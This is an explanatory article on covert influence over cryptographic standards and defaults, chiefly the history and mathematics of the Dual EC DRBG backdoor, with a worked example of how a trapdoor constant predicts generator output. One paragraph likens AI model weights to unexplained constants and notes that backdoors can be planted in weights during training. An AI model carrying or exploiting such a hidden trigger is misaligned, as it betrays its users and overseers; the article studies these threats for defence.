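# Covert influence on technical standards and vendor defaults as a source of hidden control in software

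## What is a hidden control point, and how do standards and defaults create one?

A hidden control point is a place in a technical standard, a default or a software component that lets someone other than the user read or steer a system without the user knowing. A default is the setting or component that a product uses unless someone changes it. Hidden control points exist because programmers almost never build a product from scratch. Organisations called standards bodies publish technical specifications for others to build to. Programmers take an encryption method from one of these standards, the code for it from a shared library, and the settings from whoever packaged that library. A person who logs in to a bank's website relies on many such choices, all made by other people.

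Most of the choices are presumably honest engineering. The best-documented exception is Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, appears to have designed so that its analysts could predict the output.

### Seeds, random numbers and keys

Encryption protects a message only while outsiders cannot guess the key, so programs have to pick keys at random. Because computers gather true randomness slowly, a program collects a short unpredictable input, the seed, and feeds it to a pseudorandom number generator (PRNG), an algorithm that stretches the seed into a long sequence that should be unpredictable. Standards also call it a deterministic random bit generator (DRBG), because the same seed always yields the same sequence. The generator keeps an internal state, which it uses to compute an output and then the next state.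 Anyone who learns the state at some moment can therefore compute every output that follows.

Encryption keys can leak this way even when the encryption algorithm is sound. In TLS, the protocol that secures connections to websites, each side sends some random values unencrypted and may then use the same generator to produce secret values. Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues describe in *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems* (2015) how an eavesdropper who can compute the generator's later output from the public values also gets the session keys. In his 2007 essay *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, Schneier judged that breaking the generator usually breaks the whole security system.

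An accident shows how small a change can create a hidden control point. In 2006 a developer for Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, disabled two lines of code in OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption, because a debugging tool had flagged them. Those lines supplied most of the fresh randomness used to generate keys. Until May 2008 an affected machine could produce only 32,767 different key pairs, so an attacker could compute them all in advance. The source code was public, but nobody reported the problem for about two years.

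### Backdoors, accidents and open access

A backdoor is a deliberately placed way into a system that works for anyone who knows a secret about it. The Debian flaw meets neither part of this definition, since the developer apparently meant no harm and attackers needed no secret.

In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon define what makes a backdoor deliberate by comparing what the developer intended, what the system actually does, and what the user expects. The developer intended the backdoor and the system contains it, but the user doesn't expect it. They also split every backdoor into four parts, all of which it needs to work. In a router with a secret password fixed in its code, the login prompt is the input source, the comparison with the secret password is the trigger, the code that skips the normal check is the payload, and the administrator's session is the privileged state.

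In *Backdoor*, Zdziarski (2016) proposes that a mechanism is a backdoor only if it meets three tests, of intent, consent and access. Intent rules out accidents. Consent separates a backdoor from access that a vendor grants openly, often because the law leaves it little choice. Lotus Notes, an office program of the 1990s, is an awkward case of openly granted access. US export rules limited foreign versions of such products to 40-bit keys. Lotus used 64-bit keys abroad anyway, but its program encrypted 24 bits of each key so that only the NSA could recover them, and attached the result to the message. The NSA then had to search 2^40 possible keys, about a trillion, while everyone else faced 2^64, roughly 17 million times as many. Lotus documented the scheme and even advertised it. As Schneier and colleagues concede, that makes it hard to call surreptitious, though many customers may never have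 realised it was there. For those customers it was still a hidden control point, because documenting a scheme does not ensure that users know about it.

Intent is harder to deal with than consent, because code does not record motives. The two missing lines behind the Debian flaw would look the same if someone had planned it. Thomas and Francillon suggest looking for evidence in the change history of open software, or in the differences between releases of closed software, but they do not address the social and political side of intention. Their definition also assumes that the implementer knows about the backdoor, so it fits badly when a programmer faithfully copies a compromised standard. Project Bullrun's *Vulnerability of the RNG ecosystem*, a web page by a group of cryptographers, leaves open whether the designers of Dual EC planted a backdoor, and argues that for defence it matters only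 that they had the option. That seems right as a working rule, because an investigator can often establish who was in a position to use a weakness without learning what anyone intended.

Intelligence agencies also care whether anyone else can exploit a weakness. NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", is the claim that only the party that created or found a weakness can use it. Buchanan writes in *Nobody But Us* that this idea guided the NSA for decades, with the agency aiming to secure communications against all interception except forms so difficult that only the United States could manage them. An agency can gain this exclusive access by planting a secret that only it knows, or by having resources that others lack. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a weakness that takes four acres of supercomputers to exploit, and argued that the agency had no ethical or legal duty to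 get such a weakness fixed.

NOBUS is a judgement about other people's abilities, though, and Buchanan asks how an agency could ever determine that another state cannot develop the same method. Schneier and colleagues point out that even a backdoor locked by a mathematical secret stops being exclusive if the secret leaks or is stolen.

### From a standard to a product

Five standards bodies recur in this history. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is part of the US Commerce Department and issues the cryptographic standards that federal agencies follow. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, oversees standards that industry committees draft in the United States. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, develops international standards through its national members. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, writes standards for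 telephone and radio systems. The IETF, the Internet Engineering Task Force, publishes internet protocols, including TLS. It decides by rough consensus, which means that chairs judge whether the group has answered objections, and votes are not binding.

These bodies draw on each other's texts. For example, ANSI, ISO and NIST all standardised Dual EC. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* explains that the current US standard for cryptographic modules, also called FIPS 140-3, is aligned with two ISO standards. Influence on one committee can therefore affect another's documents.

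NIST's recent and apparently harmless decision to standardise ML-KEM shows how a choice made in a standard reaches the user. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a key and should withstand attacks by quantum computers. At the standardisation stage, the people who can change the result are those who propose, evaluate and edit the standard. Project Bullrun lists what an attacker might do at this stage: design a weak random-number generator, publish reassurances about it, edit it into the standard, resist later revisions that would make it harder to exploit, and adjust related standards to make exploitation easier. Outsiders who read the finished standard cannot always find the reasons for its choices. In 2007, Schneier complained that NIST had printed Dual EC's constants in an appendix without explaining where they came from.

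Certification and public procurement then turn a recommendation into a condition of sale. Under NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, data protected by unvalidated cryptography counts as plaintext, so a federal agency that needs encryption has to use a validated module. Cisco states that it must meet the standard to sell to federal agencies. Accredited laboratories test the modules for a fee, and the programme verifies their work. Lawlor (2025), of the testing laboratory Lightship Security, advised vendors to avoid nonstandard approaches where possible and to consider rebranding a module that is already certified. This advice is commercially sensible, but it also pushes many products towards the same few pieces of code.

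The people with influence at this step are the officials who decide which algorithms qualify, the laboratories, and the vendors who choose what to submit. Outsiders can see a fair amount of this process. Hurst (2026), in *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, assembled a dataset from the public certificates, security policies, tested environments and algorithm claims. But the laboratories test for conformance to the standard, so if the standard contains a weakness, a correct implementation contains it too and passes. Certification can even discourage engineers from removing the weakness. NIST lets a product cite a module's certificate only if the module is unaltered, so an engineer who removes a suspect part may have to pay for a new validation.

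OpenSSL made ML-KEM part of its defaults before the certifiers acted. On 25 February 2025 the developer Viktor Dukhovni changed the list in OpenSSL's source code that determines which key agreement methods a program offers by default. *OpenSSL 3.5/3.6 vs 3.4*, a personal performance analysis by enterprise-tim, shows that the list went from 17 methods to eight, with X25519MLKEM768 preferred. This is a hybrid key exchange, which combines an established algorithm with a post-quantum one so that an attacker must break both. The project announced the new default with a test version in March (OpenSSL, 2025) and released it on 8 April, 42 days after the edit.

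A handful of maintainers can make such a change, and anyone can look it up in the public code or the release notes, but people may not look. The analyst found the edit while trying to explain a difference in speed, and a change that doesn't affect speed wouldn't give anyone that reason to check. A closed library has no public code history for outsiders to consult.

A changed default reaches products last. Ubuntu's *OpenSSL 3.5.0 release for Questing Quokka* announced the new library to users of that Linux distribution and listed the changed default among the most notable updates. Buyers of commercial products may be told much less. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) describes a customer who has no source code and no supported way to replace the cryptographic component. If the manufacturer has built OpenSSL into the program file, updating the computer's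 copy does nothing for that program. A program can also contain several versions of OpenSSL, each doing a different job, and only the manufacturer can say which version does which job.

The certificate is of limited help to such a buyer. NIST advises asking the vendor for a signed letter with the certificate number, which the buyer can check against the public entry, but warns that there is "no assurance" that a product uses its validated module correctly. OpenSSL also lets vendors obtain a certificate in their own name for its unchanged module, so two certificates with different names may describe the same code.

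Buyers who must use validated cryptography also have few options. The OpenSSL version with ML-KEM received its certificate in November 2026, about 19 months after its release. Ivezic (2026) reports in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* that FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to historical status on 21 September of that year, and that agencies should not include modules with those certificates in new purchases. In December, Hurst counted 854 records under the newer standard, of which 23 covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA, its companion for digital signatures.

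### Why defaults matter

Most users never change a default, so whoever sets it decides for them. Many could not change it if they tried, as with Hurst's customer. Others could but don't. The Dual EC standard included an optional procedure for generating fresh constants, which would have shut out anyone who knew the secret behind the printed ones, but Schneier guessed that most implementers would not bother to use it. Heartbleed, an OpenSSL bug that let attackers read a server's memory, provides firmer, though indirect, evidence. Schneier and colleagues cite a study that scanned servers four months after the bug became public in April 2014 and found that it had not been properly dealt with on 97% of them. Those administrators had a published fix for a publicised emergency, so they had far more reason to act than a user who has had no warning about an unremarkable setting.

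The same inertia can also serve good ends. OpenSSL's 2025 change gave post-quantum protection to people who had never heard of it. Because a default reaches people who never choose it, it is a better target for someone who wants covert access than the list of available options. An algorithm that sits unused in a standard exposes nobody, so Project Bullrun describes the attacker's aim as getting the generator into libraries "preferably as default".

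### Four places where control can enter

Control can enter through the algorithm. Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, sold devices with weakened ciphers, and Crypto Museum, a site on the history of such equipment, lists shortening the effective key as another popular method. Control can also enter through the constants, the fixed numbers that a standard specifies for an algorithm, as in Dual EC. It can enter through the implementation, the code that carries out the algorithm, where a small edit can have a large effect, as with Debian's two missing lines. Finally, it can enter through the shipped settings. RSA Security made Dual EC the default in its BSAFE library, reportedly for payment from the NSA. A factory password that is the same on every device is another such setting.

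These places suit different purposes. Schneier and colleagues rated nine methods of sabotage on ten properties, including how many people must be in on it, how easily the culprit can plead innocence, and how well the culprit can keep others from exploiting the weakness. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. Only planted constants scored high for keeping others out. This method scored badly on secrecy of the plot, since someone has to get the constants past a committee, and on deniability, since nobody can plausibly hold the matching secret by accident. Tampering with an implementation has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. One insider can often do it and later call it a mistake, but once the flaw becomes public, any attacker can use it. A NOBUS weakness therefore tends to require influence over a design, which involves more people and leaves more written records.

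Trained AI models raise the same questions. A trained model is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on its weights, a very large collection of numbers that no programmer types in. A training procedure typically starts with random values from a PRNG and adjusts them step by step until the model's outputs fit the training data, which is the text, images or other records that its developers have collected. Developers can then publish the weights as a file, and other companies build products on it much as they build on OpenSSL. Anyone who downloads the weights can see every number and still not know why it has that value, as with a standard's unexplained constants. Researchers have shown that an attacker can plant a backdoor in the weights during training.

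## How does the backdoor in Dual EC DRBG work?

Dual EC DRBG uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. A designer can choose them so that a secret number connects them. Anyone who knows that number can use about 30 bytes of the generator's output to work out what it will produce next. The only unfamiliar mathematics needed to explain this is multiplying a point by a number.

### Points and their multiples

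In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a set of points (x, y) with whole-number coordinates for which y² and x³ + ax + b leave the same remainder when divided by a fixed prime number p. NIST's *SP 800-90* (2007), the standard that contains Dual EC, offers three such curves. The figures below are for the smallest, P-256, whose coordinates are 256 bits (32 bytes) long.

A formula combines any two points on the curve into another point on the curve. Mathematicians call this addition because neither the order of the points nor their grouping affects the result. Adding k copies of P gives the point kP, an operation called scalar multiplication. Project Bullrun's *Description of Dual EC* explains that this is fast even when k is enormous, because a computer can double P repeatedly to get 2P, 4P, 8P and so on, then add up the ones it needs. For a 256-bit k, that takes a few hundred additions.

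Nobody has found a fast way to compute k from P and kP, which is called the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem. By NIST's formula, the best known attack on P-256 takes roughly 2^128 steps, far more than today's computers can perform.

### The generator

The internal state of Dual EC is a number, s. Writing x(R) for the x-coordinate of a point R, each step of the generator does two things:

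1. It replaces the state s with x(sP).
2. It computes x(sQ) from the new state, and outputs all but the first 16 bits.

If the starting state is s0, the first new state is s1 = x(s0P) and the first output comes from x(s1Q). The next state is s2 = x(s1P), and the next output comes from x(s2Q).

The generator uses s1 twice, once with Q to make an output that outsiders may see and once with P to make the next secret state. The standard correctly states that someone who sees the first output cannot work out s1 without solving the discrete logarithm problem, but an attacker doesn't need s1, only a way to get from s1Q to s1P.

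### The secret that connects P and Q

Suppose an attacker knows a number d such that P = dQ, and for the moment suppose that the generator outputs the whole x-coordinate. The attacker puts that x-coordinate into the curve equation, solves for y, and so recovers the point s1Q. Multiplying this point by d gives

d(s1Q) = s1(dQ) = s1P.

The x-coordinate of s1P is s2, the generator's next state, which lets the attacker compute every later output. Solving for y gives two answers, y and −y, but both lead to the same x-coordinate after multiplication, so the attacker can use either.

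Making such a pair of points takes only one random number, one scalar multiplication and one short calculation. P is the curve's usual base point, so the designer only has to choose Q. As Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* explains, the designer picks a secret number e and publishes Q = eP. The number of points on the curve is a prime, n, so the designer can quickly compute the number d for which de leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. Then dQ = deP = P.

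An attacker who knows d can use the backdoor to predict later outputs but not to recover earlier ones. Seeing one full block can expose up to about 129 gigabytes of output, because NIST lets the generator produce up to 2^32 blocks of 30 bytes each before it must take in a fresh seed. After that, the attacker needs to see another full block to predict the output again.

### A version with small numbers

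Multiplying modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23, can replace adding points. Raising a number to the power k then replaces adding k copies of a point.

Take Q = 5 and the secret d = 7. Then P = 5^7 = 78,125, which leaves remainder 17, so P = 17. The standard would print 5 and 17 and leave out the 7. A user's generator starts from the secret state 3:

| Step | Secret state | Visible output |
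|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17^3 = 14 | 5^14 = 13 |
| 2 | 17^14 = 9 | 5^9 = 11 |
| 3 | 17^9 = 7 | 5^7 = 17 |

The attacker sees the first output, 13, and computes the generator's next state, 13^7 = 9, without having seen 3 or 14. The attacker then computes the second output, 5^9 = 11, before the user's program produces it. The attacker can predict the third output in the same way.

The method works because 13 is 5^14. Raising 13 to the seventh power gives (5^14)^7, which equals (5^7)^14, or 17^14. The order of the exponents doesn't matter, just as the order of d and s1 didn't matter on the curve.

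Anyone can find the secret 7 in this example by trying the powers of 5 one at a time, since there are only 22 of them. On P-256 the same search is infeasible, so only someone who started with the secret could use the backdoor. Unlike in the real standard, the attacker in this example also sees the complete output, and the generator runs without interruption.

### The missing 16 bits

The generator drops the first 16 bits of each 256-bit x-coordinate, so the attacker sees 30 of its 32 bytes. NIST's statistical reason for dropping some bits was that only about half of all 256-bit numbers are the x-coordinate of a point on the curve. If a program published 255 of the bits, an observer could work out the last one whenever only one of its two possible values gave a point, which would happen about half the time. NIST calculated that dropping at least 13 bits makes this effect negligible, and rounded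 up to 16 so that the output is a whole number of bytes.

Sixteen missing bits are only a small obstacle for someone who knows d, because they have just 2^16, or 65,536, possible values. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Put each of the 65,536 values in front of the 30 visible bytes, to make a full candidate x-coordinate.
2. Put each candidate into the curve equation, and discard those for which no y exists. About half remain, or some 32,768.
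3. Multiply each remaining point by d, which gives a candidate for the next state.
4. Compute the output that each candidate state would produce, and compare it with the next bytes that the victim actually sends.

Each additional byte the generator withheld would multiply this work by 256. If it withheld half of the x-coordinate, the attacker would face 2^128 candidates and the backdoor would be useless. NIST let implementers drop more bits but advised them to keep the maximum for speed. According to an appendix, heavier truncation also weakens one of the mathematical guarantees that the outputs are evenly spread. The speed argument is unconvincing because Schneier described the generator as three orders of magnitude slower than the others in the same document.

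Cryptographers had also complained in 2006 that the outputs were measurably biased. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) observe in *Dual EC* that the obvious remedy, outputting far fewer bits per step, would also have closed the backdoor, although nobody had yet publicly announced that there might be one.

### Shumow and Ferguson's demonstration

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, researchers at Microsoft, made that announcement in a short talk at the Crypto conference in August 2007. Their slides, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*, describe the attack and an experiment. Others had noticed the problem earlier without drawing public attention to it.

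Shumow and Ferguson could not test the attack on NIST's own Q because they didn't know the secret number for it. Instead, they chose a random secret number, used it to compute their own Q on the P-256 curve, and substituted this point for NIST's. They left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. They then gave the attack 32 bytes of output, which is one full block and the first two bytes of the next, and used the two extra bytes to eliminate wrong candidates. They report that 32 bytes were enough to identify the internal state in every experiment.

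The slides do not give the number of experiments, and two extra bytes look slightly too few to work every time. With around 32,768 wrong candidates, each having a 1 in 65,536 probability of matching by chance, there should be an average of 0.5 false matches. A third byte cuts that average to about 0.002, so the problem hardly matters in practice.

The experiment shows that a designer could have planted a working backdoor in this algorithm, but not that one did. Shumow and Ferguson wrote that they were not accusing NIST of intentionally putting one there. They claimed that the generator's unpredictability depends on a single instance of the discrete logarithm problem, the one that connects P and Q, and said they did not know whether the designer already had the solution.

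That would be a serious flaw even if the designer were honest. In most uses of elliptic curves, each person has a separate secret, so an attacker who solves one instance breaks one person's key. But everyone who uses the printed P and Q shares the same instance. Schneier noted that whoever solved it could publish the answer and make every implementation insecure.

### Additional input and the 2007 change

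The standard also lets a program supply additional input, such as the time or a counter value, with each request for random numbers. NIST encouraged this for all its generators. Dual EC puts the additional input through a hash function, which scrambles data of any length into a fixed-length number. It then combines the result with its state by XOR, which compares two binary numbers position by position and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree.

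In the June 2006 version, additional input often stopped the attack, even when the attacker knew the input. The attacker can get s1P from the visible output, but the generator computes its next state by multiplying P by s1 XOR h, where h is the hashed input. If the generator added h to s1 instead, the attacker could compute hP and add it to s1P. This doesn't work with XOR. Each 1 in h flips the corresponding bit of s1, which raises s1 if that bit was 0 and lowers it if the bit was 1, and the attacker doesn't know the bits of s1.

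In the small example, after the output 13, the attacker knows the value 17^14 = 9 but not the exponent 14. If h is 1, the XOR raises an even exponent by one and lowers an odd exponent by one, so the next state is either 17^15 = 15 or 17^13 = 10, and the attacker has to consider both. A typical 256-bit h contains about 128 ones, and each doubles the number of possibilities, to about 2^128 in total.

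This protection was incomplete because the generator mixes in additional input only once per request, before the first block. If a program requested more than 30 bytes at once, an attacker who saw enough of them could move from one block to the next within that request, since no additional input was XORed into the state between blocks. After that, the attacker only had to guess the additional input for later requests.

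In March 2007 NIST revised the standard and added one more state update at the end of every request. The two versions differ as follows:

- **June 2006:** output from x(s1Q), then XOR h with s1, then multiply P by the result.
- **March 2007:** output from x(s1Q), then compute s2 = x(s1P), then XOR h with s2, then multiply P by the result.

In the later version, the generator applies XOR to s2, the number that the backdoor gives the attacker. An attacker who can guess the additional input can therefore perform the same XOR and continue predicting the generator's output. In the small example, the extra step takes the state from 14 to 9. The attacker has already computed 9 from the output, so they can calculate that 9 XOR 1 is 8. In either version, input that the attacker cannot guess still protects later outputs, but the time of day and a counter are often guessable.

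NIST's stated reason for the new step is that it provides "backtracking resistance", which means that someone who steals the generator's current state should be unable to compute earlier outputs from it. This reason appears last of the four items in the 2007 document's list of revisions. The 2006 version fell slightly short because a thief could recompute the most recent block, though nothing before it. The main text of the 2007 document nevertheless still describes backtracking resistance as inherent in the algorithm.

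Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* argues that a simpler repair was available, in which the generator would produce its output before mixing in the additional input and updating the state. This order gives full backtracking resistance, runs 1.5 times as fast when each request takes one block, and would have left the obstacle to the backdoor in place. The page adds that the self-tests required for certification defeat the purpose of the extra step anyway, because they make a module keep the previous state in memory.

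The official reason therefore describes a real but minor problem, and NIST chose a slow solution that happened to help anyone who knew d. This is suspicious, but it is not evidence of a plan. Project Bullrun calls the purpose of the change unclear. It offers a theory that NIST, unaware of the backdoor, introduced additional input to make Dual EC consistent with its other generators, and that the NSA asked for the update once it realised what had happened.

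The change went largely unnoticed for years, although NIST had listed it openly. The cryptographer Tanja Lange spotted it in January 2014. Two colleagues had already realised that the backdoor depended on this step, but had not known that it was added later. The diagram in the standard never showed the step. It was still in NIST's *SP 800-90A* (2012) and disappeared only when NIST removed the whole generator from the next revision.

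### Why nobody can tell by looking

An expert cannot tell by examining P and Q whether somebody knows the secret number d for which P = dQ. Because the number of points on the curve is prime, every point is a multiple of every other, apart from the point that acts as zero. Such a d therefore exists for any Q a designer might publish, including one chosen innocently.

An honest designer could pick Q at random, while a dishonest one could pick e at random and publish Q = eP. Each possible Q corresponds to exactly one e, so both methods produce every point with the same probability, and no test of Q can show which method was used. Even a mathematician who managed to compute d would not learn who else had known it.

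Someone who knows d can prove it by publishing the number, since anyone can check that dQ equals P, but someone who doesn't know d has no way to prove that. This matters for any later argument about guilt, because even a designer who had thrown e away could not prove it. Schneier drew the same conclusion in 2007, writing that whoever produced the constants might have the key and that neither NIST nor anyone else could show otherwise.

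A designer can choose Q by a method that never involves e, such as the optional procedure for generating fresh constants in the standard's appendix. Someone picks an arbitrary string, called a seed, and publishes it. A hash function and a fixed procedure then turn the seed into a point on the curve, and anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm the result. This removes the risk because a designer who wants to know e has to start with e, compute Q from it, and then find a seed that produces that particular point, which a good hash function makes infeasible. Trying a billion seeds doesn't help, because the designer wouldn't know e for any of the resulting points.

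The published string is essential because a vendor that replaced NIST's Q with an unexplained point of its own would only have changed who might hold the secret. The appendix therefore requires a separate string for each of P and Q, and requires the software to regenerate and compare the points during its self-tests. Shumow and Ferguson suggested going further and using a new random Q for each instance of the generator, so that no single secret could expose every user.

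However, the same appendix recommended the printed points, supposedly to keep users from picking weak ones, and products that needed federal certification had to use them. John Kelsey, one of the standard's two listed authors, discussed the option of using other points in slides from December 2013, which Project Bullrun quotes: "As far as we know, nobody actually did this."

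## How did Dual EC become a standard and a product default?

The NSA contributed Dual EC to a committee that writes standards for the American financial industry. ISO adopted the generator in 2005 and NIST in 2006, both with the NSA's choice of P and Q. Several cryptographers objected, but the standards bodies made only small concessions. NIST withdrew the generator only after newspapers published leaked NSA documents in 2013.

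### From a banking committee to ISO

Accredited Standards Committee X9 drafts financial standards under ANSI. In 1998 it began work on X9.82, a standard for random number generation, and assigned it to a working group called X9F1. The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), an outside review that NIST requested after the leaks, gives the fullest account of the process. NIST supplied the editor for the part on pseudorandom number generators, and the editor's role was to add members' contributions as the group directed. The NSA contributed Dual EC and a generator built from a hash function, and NIST contributed two designs of its own. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the review panel, dated the addition of Dual EC to 2003.

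NIST's staff concentrated on their own designs, and none of them specialised in elliptic curves at the time. In an internal draft, John Kelsey of NIST suggested that a very conservative system might use Dual EC. He added in brackets that he was "really blowing smoke here" and asked for help from someone who understood the attacks. Bernstein and colleagues found the note among papers NIST released under freedom of information law. Few outsiders could correct him, because ANSI charges for its standards and X9F1 did not work in public.

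ISO was writing its own standard at the same time, without Dual EC. By the summer of 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved a draft, and most of the comments were requests for minor corrections. The United States objected to the whole document and submitted a 153-page replacement taken from X9.82, which it conceded was unfinished. ISO accepted the American text as the basis for its standard, which it published in 2005 with Dual EC included.

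Bernstein and colleagues call this a blunt takeover and attribute it to the NSA. The American comment shows that the United States pushed the text through, but not who in the American delegation wanted Dual EC in it. The attachment already contained the points P and Q that NIST later printed, so the designers had settled on them by 2003.

### Questions about the two points

NIST held a public workshop on random numbers in July 2004. Several NSA employees took part, but Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented Dual EC, and the workshop papers listed no designer. Johnson acknowledged that the generator was slow but argued that it offered "increased assurance".

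On 27 October 2004 Kelsey emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied within half an hour that Q was, in essence, the public key for some random private key. In other words, Q was P multiplied by a secret number, the calculation that creates the backdoor. He added that Q could also have come from an open procedure, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he could not discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not understood why this mattered.

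In 2005, according to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson told the ANSI group about the attack that he and Dan Shumow made public in 2007. The NSA answered that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way. It also wanted existing devices that used those points to qualify for federal certification, and thought it reasonable to let other users generate their own.

X9F1 and NIST therefore added the optional procedure for generating fresh points. However, the June 2004 draft already limited certification to the printed points, and the editors did not change that rule when they added the option. They may have overlooked the conflict. But, as Felten observed, NIST also never explained why anyone might want other points.

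Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the review panel, rejected the argument about existing devices. Two computers can communicate without using the same random number generator, so NIST could have certified other points without affecting any product already in use. Bernstein and colleagues similarly suggest that NIST could have recommended a new, openly generated Q and kept the NSA's as an option. NIST's staff told the panel that they had made no larger change because the Defense Department already used the algorithm and they thought a backdoor unlikely.

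### The Certicom patent application

Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone, two other participants in the ANSI discussions, had found the same weakness by January 2005. They worked for Certicom, a Canadian company that held patents on elliptic curve cryptography. That month, Certicom filed a provisional patent application stating that whoever chose the points might hold a trapdoor to the generator's future output.

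The application covered both using the trapdoor and avoiding it. Certicom proposed that "trusted law enforcement agents" could hold the secret number, and pointed out that TLS servers already send suitable random values unencrypted. It also proposed avoiding the trapdoor through much the same open procedure that Johnson could not discuss.

The US patent office sends applications that might affect national security to defence agencies, which can recommend secrecy. It sent this application to the Defense Department in the spring of 2005, and the department advised against secrecy in February 2006. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the NSA knew about the backdoor by April 2005. The NSA also advised against secrecy for the full application in April 2007, but the World Intellectual Property Organization had already published the text on 27 July 2006.

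A full description of the backdoor was therefore public a month after NIST issued its standard, and more than a year before Shumow and Ferguson's talk, but hardly anyone read it until December 2013. Brown said in January 2014 that he had tried to make the possibility of a backdoor known, "at first quietly", through the patent and a comment in a March 2006 paper. He had expected the later publicity to make X9F1 and NIST withdraw the default points.

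A patent application is a poor way to warn people, because the editors of a standard have no duty to read or answer it. Certicom also stood to earn money from either use of the idea. The application shows that experts understood the danger before NIST published the standard, but not who held the secret for the points printed in it.

### NIST's standard and the complaints about bias

NIST published its draft of SP 800-90 on 16 December 2005 and gave the public until 1 February to comment. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, showed that the output was more biased than Johnson had acknowledged at the workshop. He considered the practical effect modest but thought the flaw unacceptable in a generator whose appeal was its basis in number theory. In May, Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko of Eindhoven improved his attack and called Dual EC insecure. They said there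 would be no reason to use even a version that output far fewer bits.

Both papers arrived after the deadline, but NIST had acted on comments sent on 3 February and 31 March, and was still editing in May. The deadline therefore does not explain why it left the bias uncorrected. According to Felten, NIST accepted the NSA's insistence that no correction was necessary. Discarding more of each output would have corrected the bias and also closed the backdoor, which Felten suggested might be why the NSA opposed it. The wish to keep existing devices eligible for certification could also explain the NSA's position.

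NIST issued the standard in June 2006 with Dual EC as one of four generators. Project Bullrun points out that NIST described Dual EC as the only one of the four whose security was related to a hard problem in number theory. The standard's listed authors were Elaine Barker and Kelsey, both of NIST. Bernstein and colleagues know of no document from the time that publicly named the NSA as Dual EC's designer.

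Shumow and Ferguson's talk in August 2007 and Schneier's article that November brought the problem to a much wider audience. X9F1 discussed it but changed nothing. Although NIST had had Johnson's email for three years, Barker wrote to Schneier that the agency was keeping the algorithm because it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have, the 'secret numbers'". Preneel called this evasive and thought NIST should have found out who generated the points and told the public.

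NIST's staff later told the review panel that they had asked whether they believed Dual EC had a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. They blamed misplaced trust in the NSA, an insular committee and careless handling of objections. They had reasons to listen to the NSA, which had far more expertise and had strengthened earlier standards. The law also required NIST to consult agencies such as the NSA. Under a 1989 agreement, either agency could take an unresolved dispute to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and NIST could not act until the dispute was resolved. Felten thought this might have amounted to a veto, although there is no record that the NSA used it over Dual EC.

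### How Dual EC became the default in BSAFE

The standard offered three faster generators, and by the end of 2007 most cryptographers considered Dual EC dead. But companies had begun implementing X9's draft before NIST finished its own standard. In 2014 NIST counted more than 50 certified modules that contained Dual EC, though it cautioned that this did not mean security products used it widely.

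RSA Security's BSAFE library, by contrast, used Dual EC by default. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default.

A payment would explain why RSA sold such a slow generator as its default. The claim that RSA was paid rests on Reuters' reporting, since nobody has published the contract. Even if that reporting is entirely accurate, the payment would not show that RSA knew about a backdoor. A company could accept money to support an algorithm that an important government customer wanted, particularly one that NIST had approved.

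In May 2014, Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, gave a different account of the agency's aims. He said he had told the people writing the standard that nobody else would use Dual EC because it was ugly and slow, and that the NSA wanted it in the standard for its own use. He also said he had been happy for others to choose their own parameters.

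George's account fits what the NSA told X9F1 in 2005, but not the certification rule or the reported payment. An agency that wanted the generator only for itself had no obvious reason to pay to make it the default in a commercial library. George worked on the side of the NSA that protects American communications, so he may not have known what its intelligence side was doing. As of 2015, Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from the NSA on either the rule or the payment.

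### The leaks of 2013

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported on documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. The documents described Bullrun, an NSA programme for defeating encryption, and the SIGINT Enabling Project, which worked to make commercial products easier to exploit. SIGINT, or signals intelligence, is the interception of communications.

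The newspapers published some of the documents. One listed the SIGINT Enabling Project's aims, which included inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influencing "policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies". This is direct evidence that the NSA had a programme to weaken standards, but the published passages name no algorithm.

The link to Dual EC comes from the *New York Times*, which described classified memos but did not publish them. The newspaper reported that the memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness two Microsoft cryptographers found in 2007. It also reported that the agency had written the standard and pushed it on the international group, an effort the agency privately called "a challenge in finesse". Bernstein and colleagues presume that this phrase refers to the American intervention at ISO.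 The article did not name Dual EC, but the date of the standard and the reference to Microsoft left little doubt that Dual EC was meant, and the newspaper named it a few days later.

### NIST's withdrawal and the outside review

Within a week, NIST advised the public to stop using Dual EC and reopened the standard for comment. On 21 April 2014 it removed Dual EC from the draft of the standard's next version and told users to switch to one of the other three generators. Kelsey (2015) presented cryptographers with a timeline of these events and the review that NIST's director requested in February 2014.

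The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recruited seven experts from universities, industry and ANSI. They had to report individually, because federal rules on advisory committees did not allow them to issue a joint finding. They agreed that NIST's process had failed, but they disagreed about intent:

- Felten thought it highly likely that the NSA had created a trapdoor, and that NIST had believed in good faith that there was none.
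- Preneel found NIST negligent, but said he had too little information to decide whether it was complicit.
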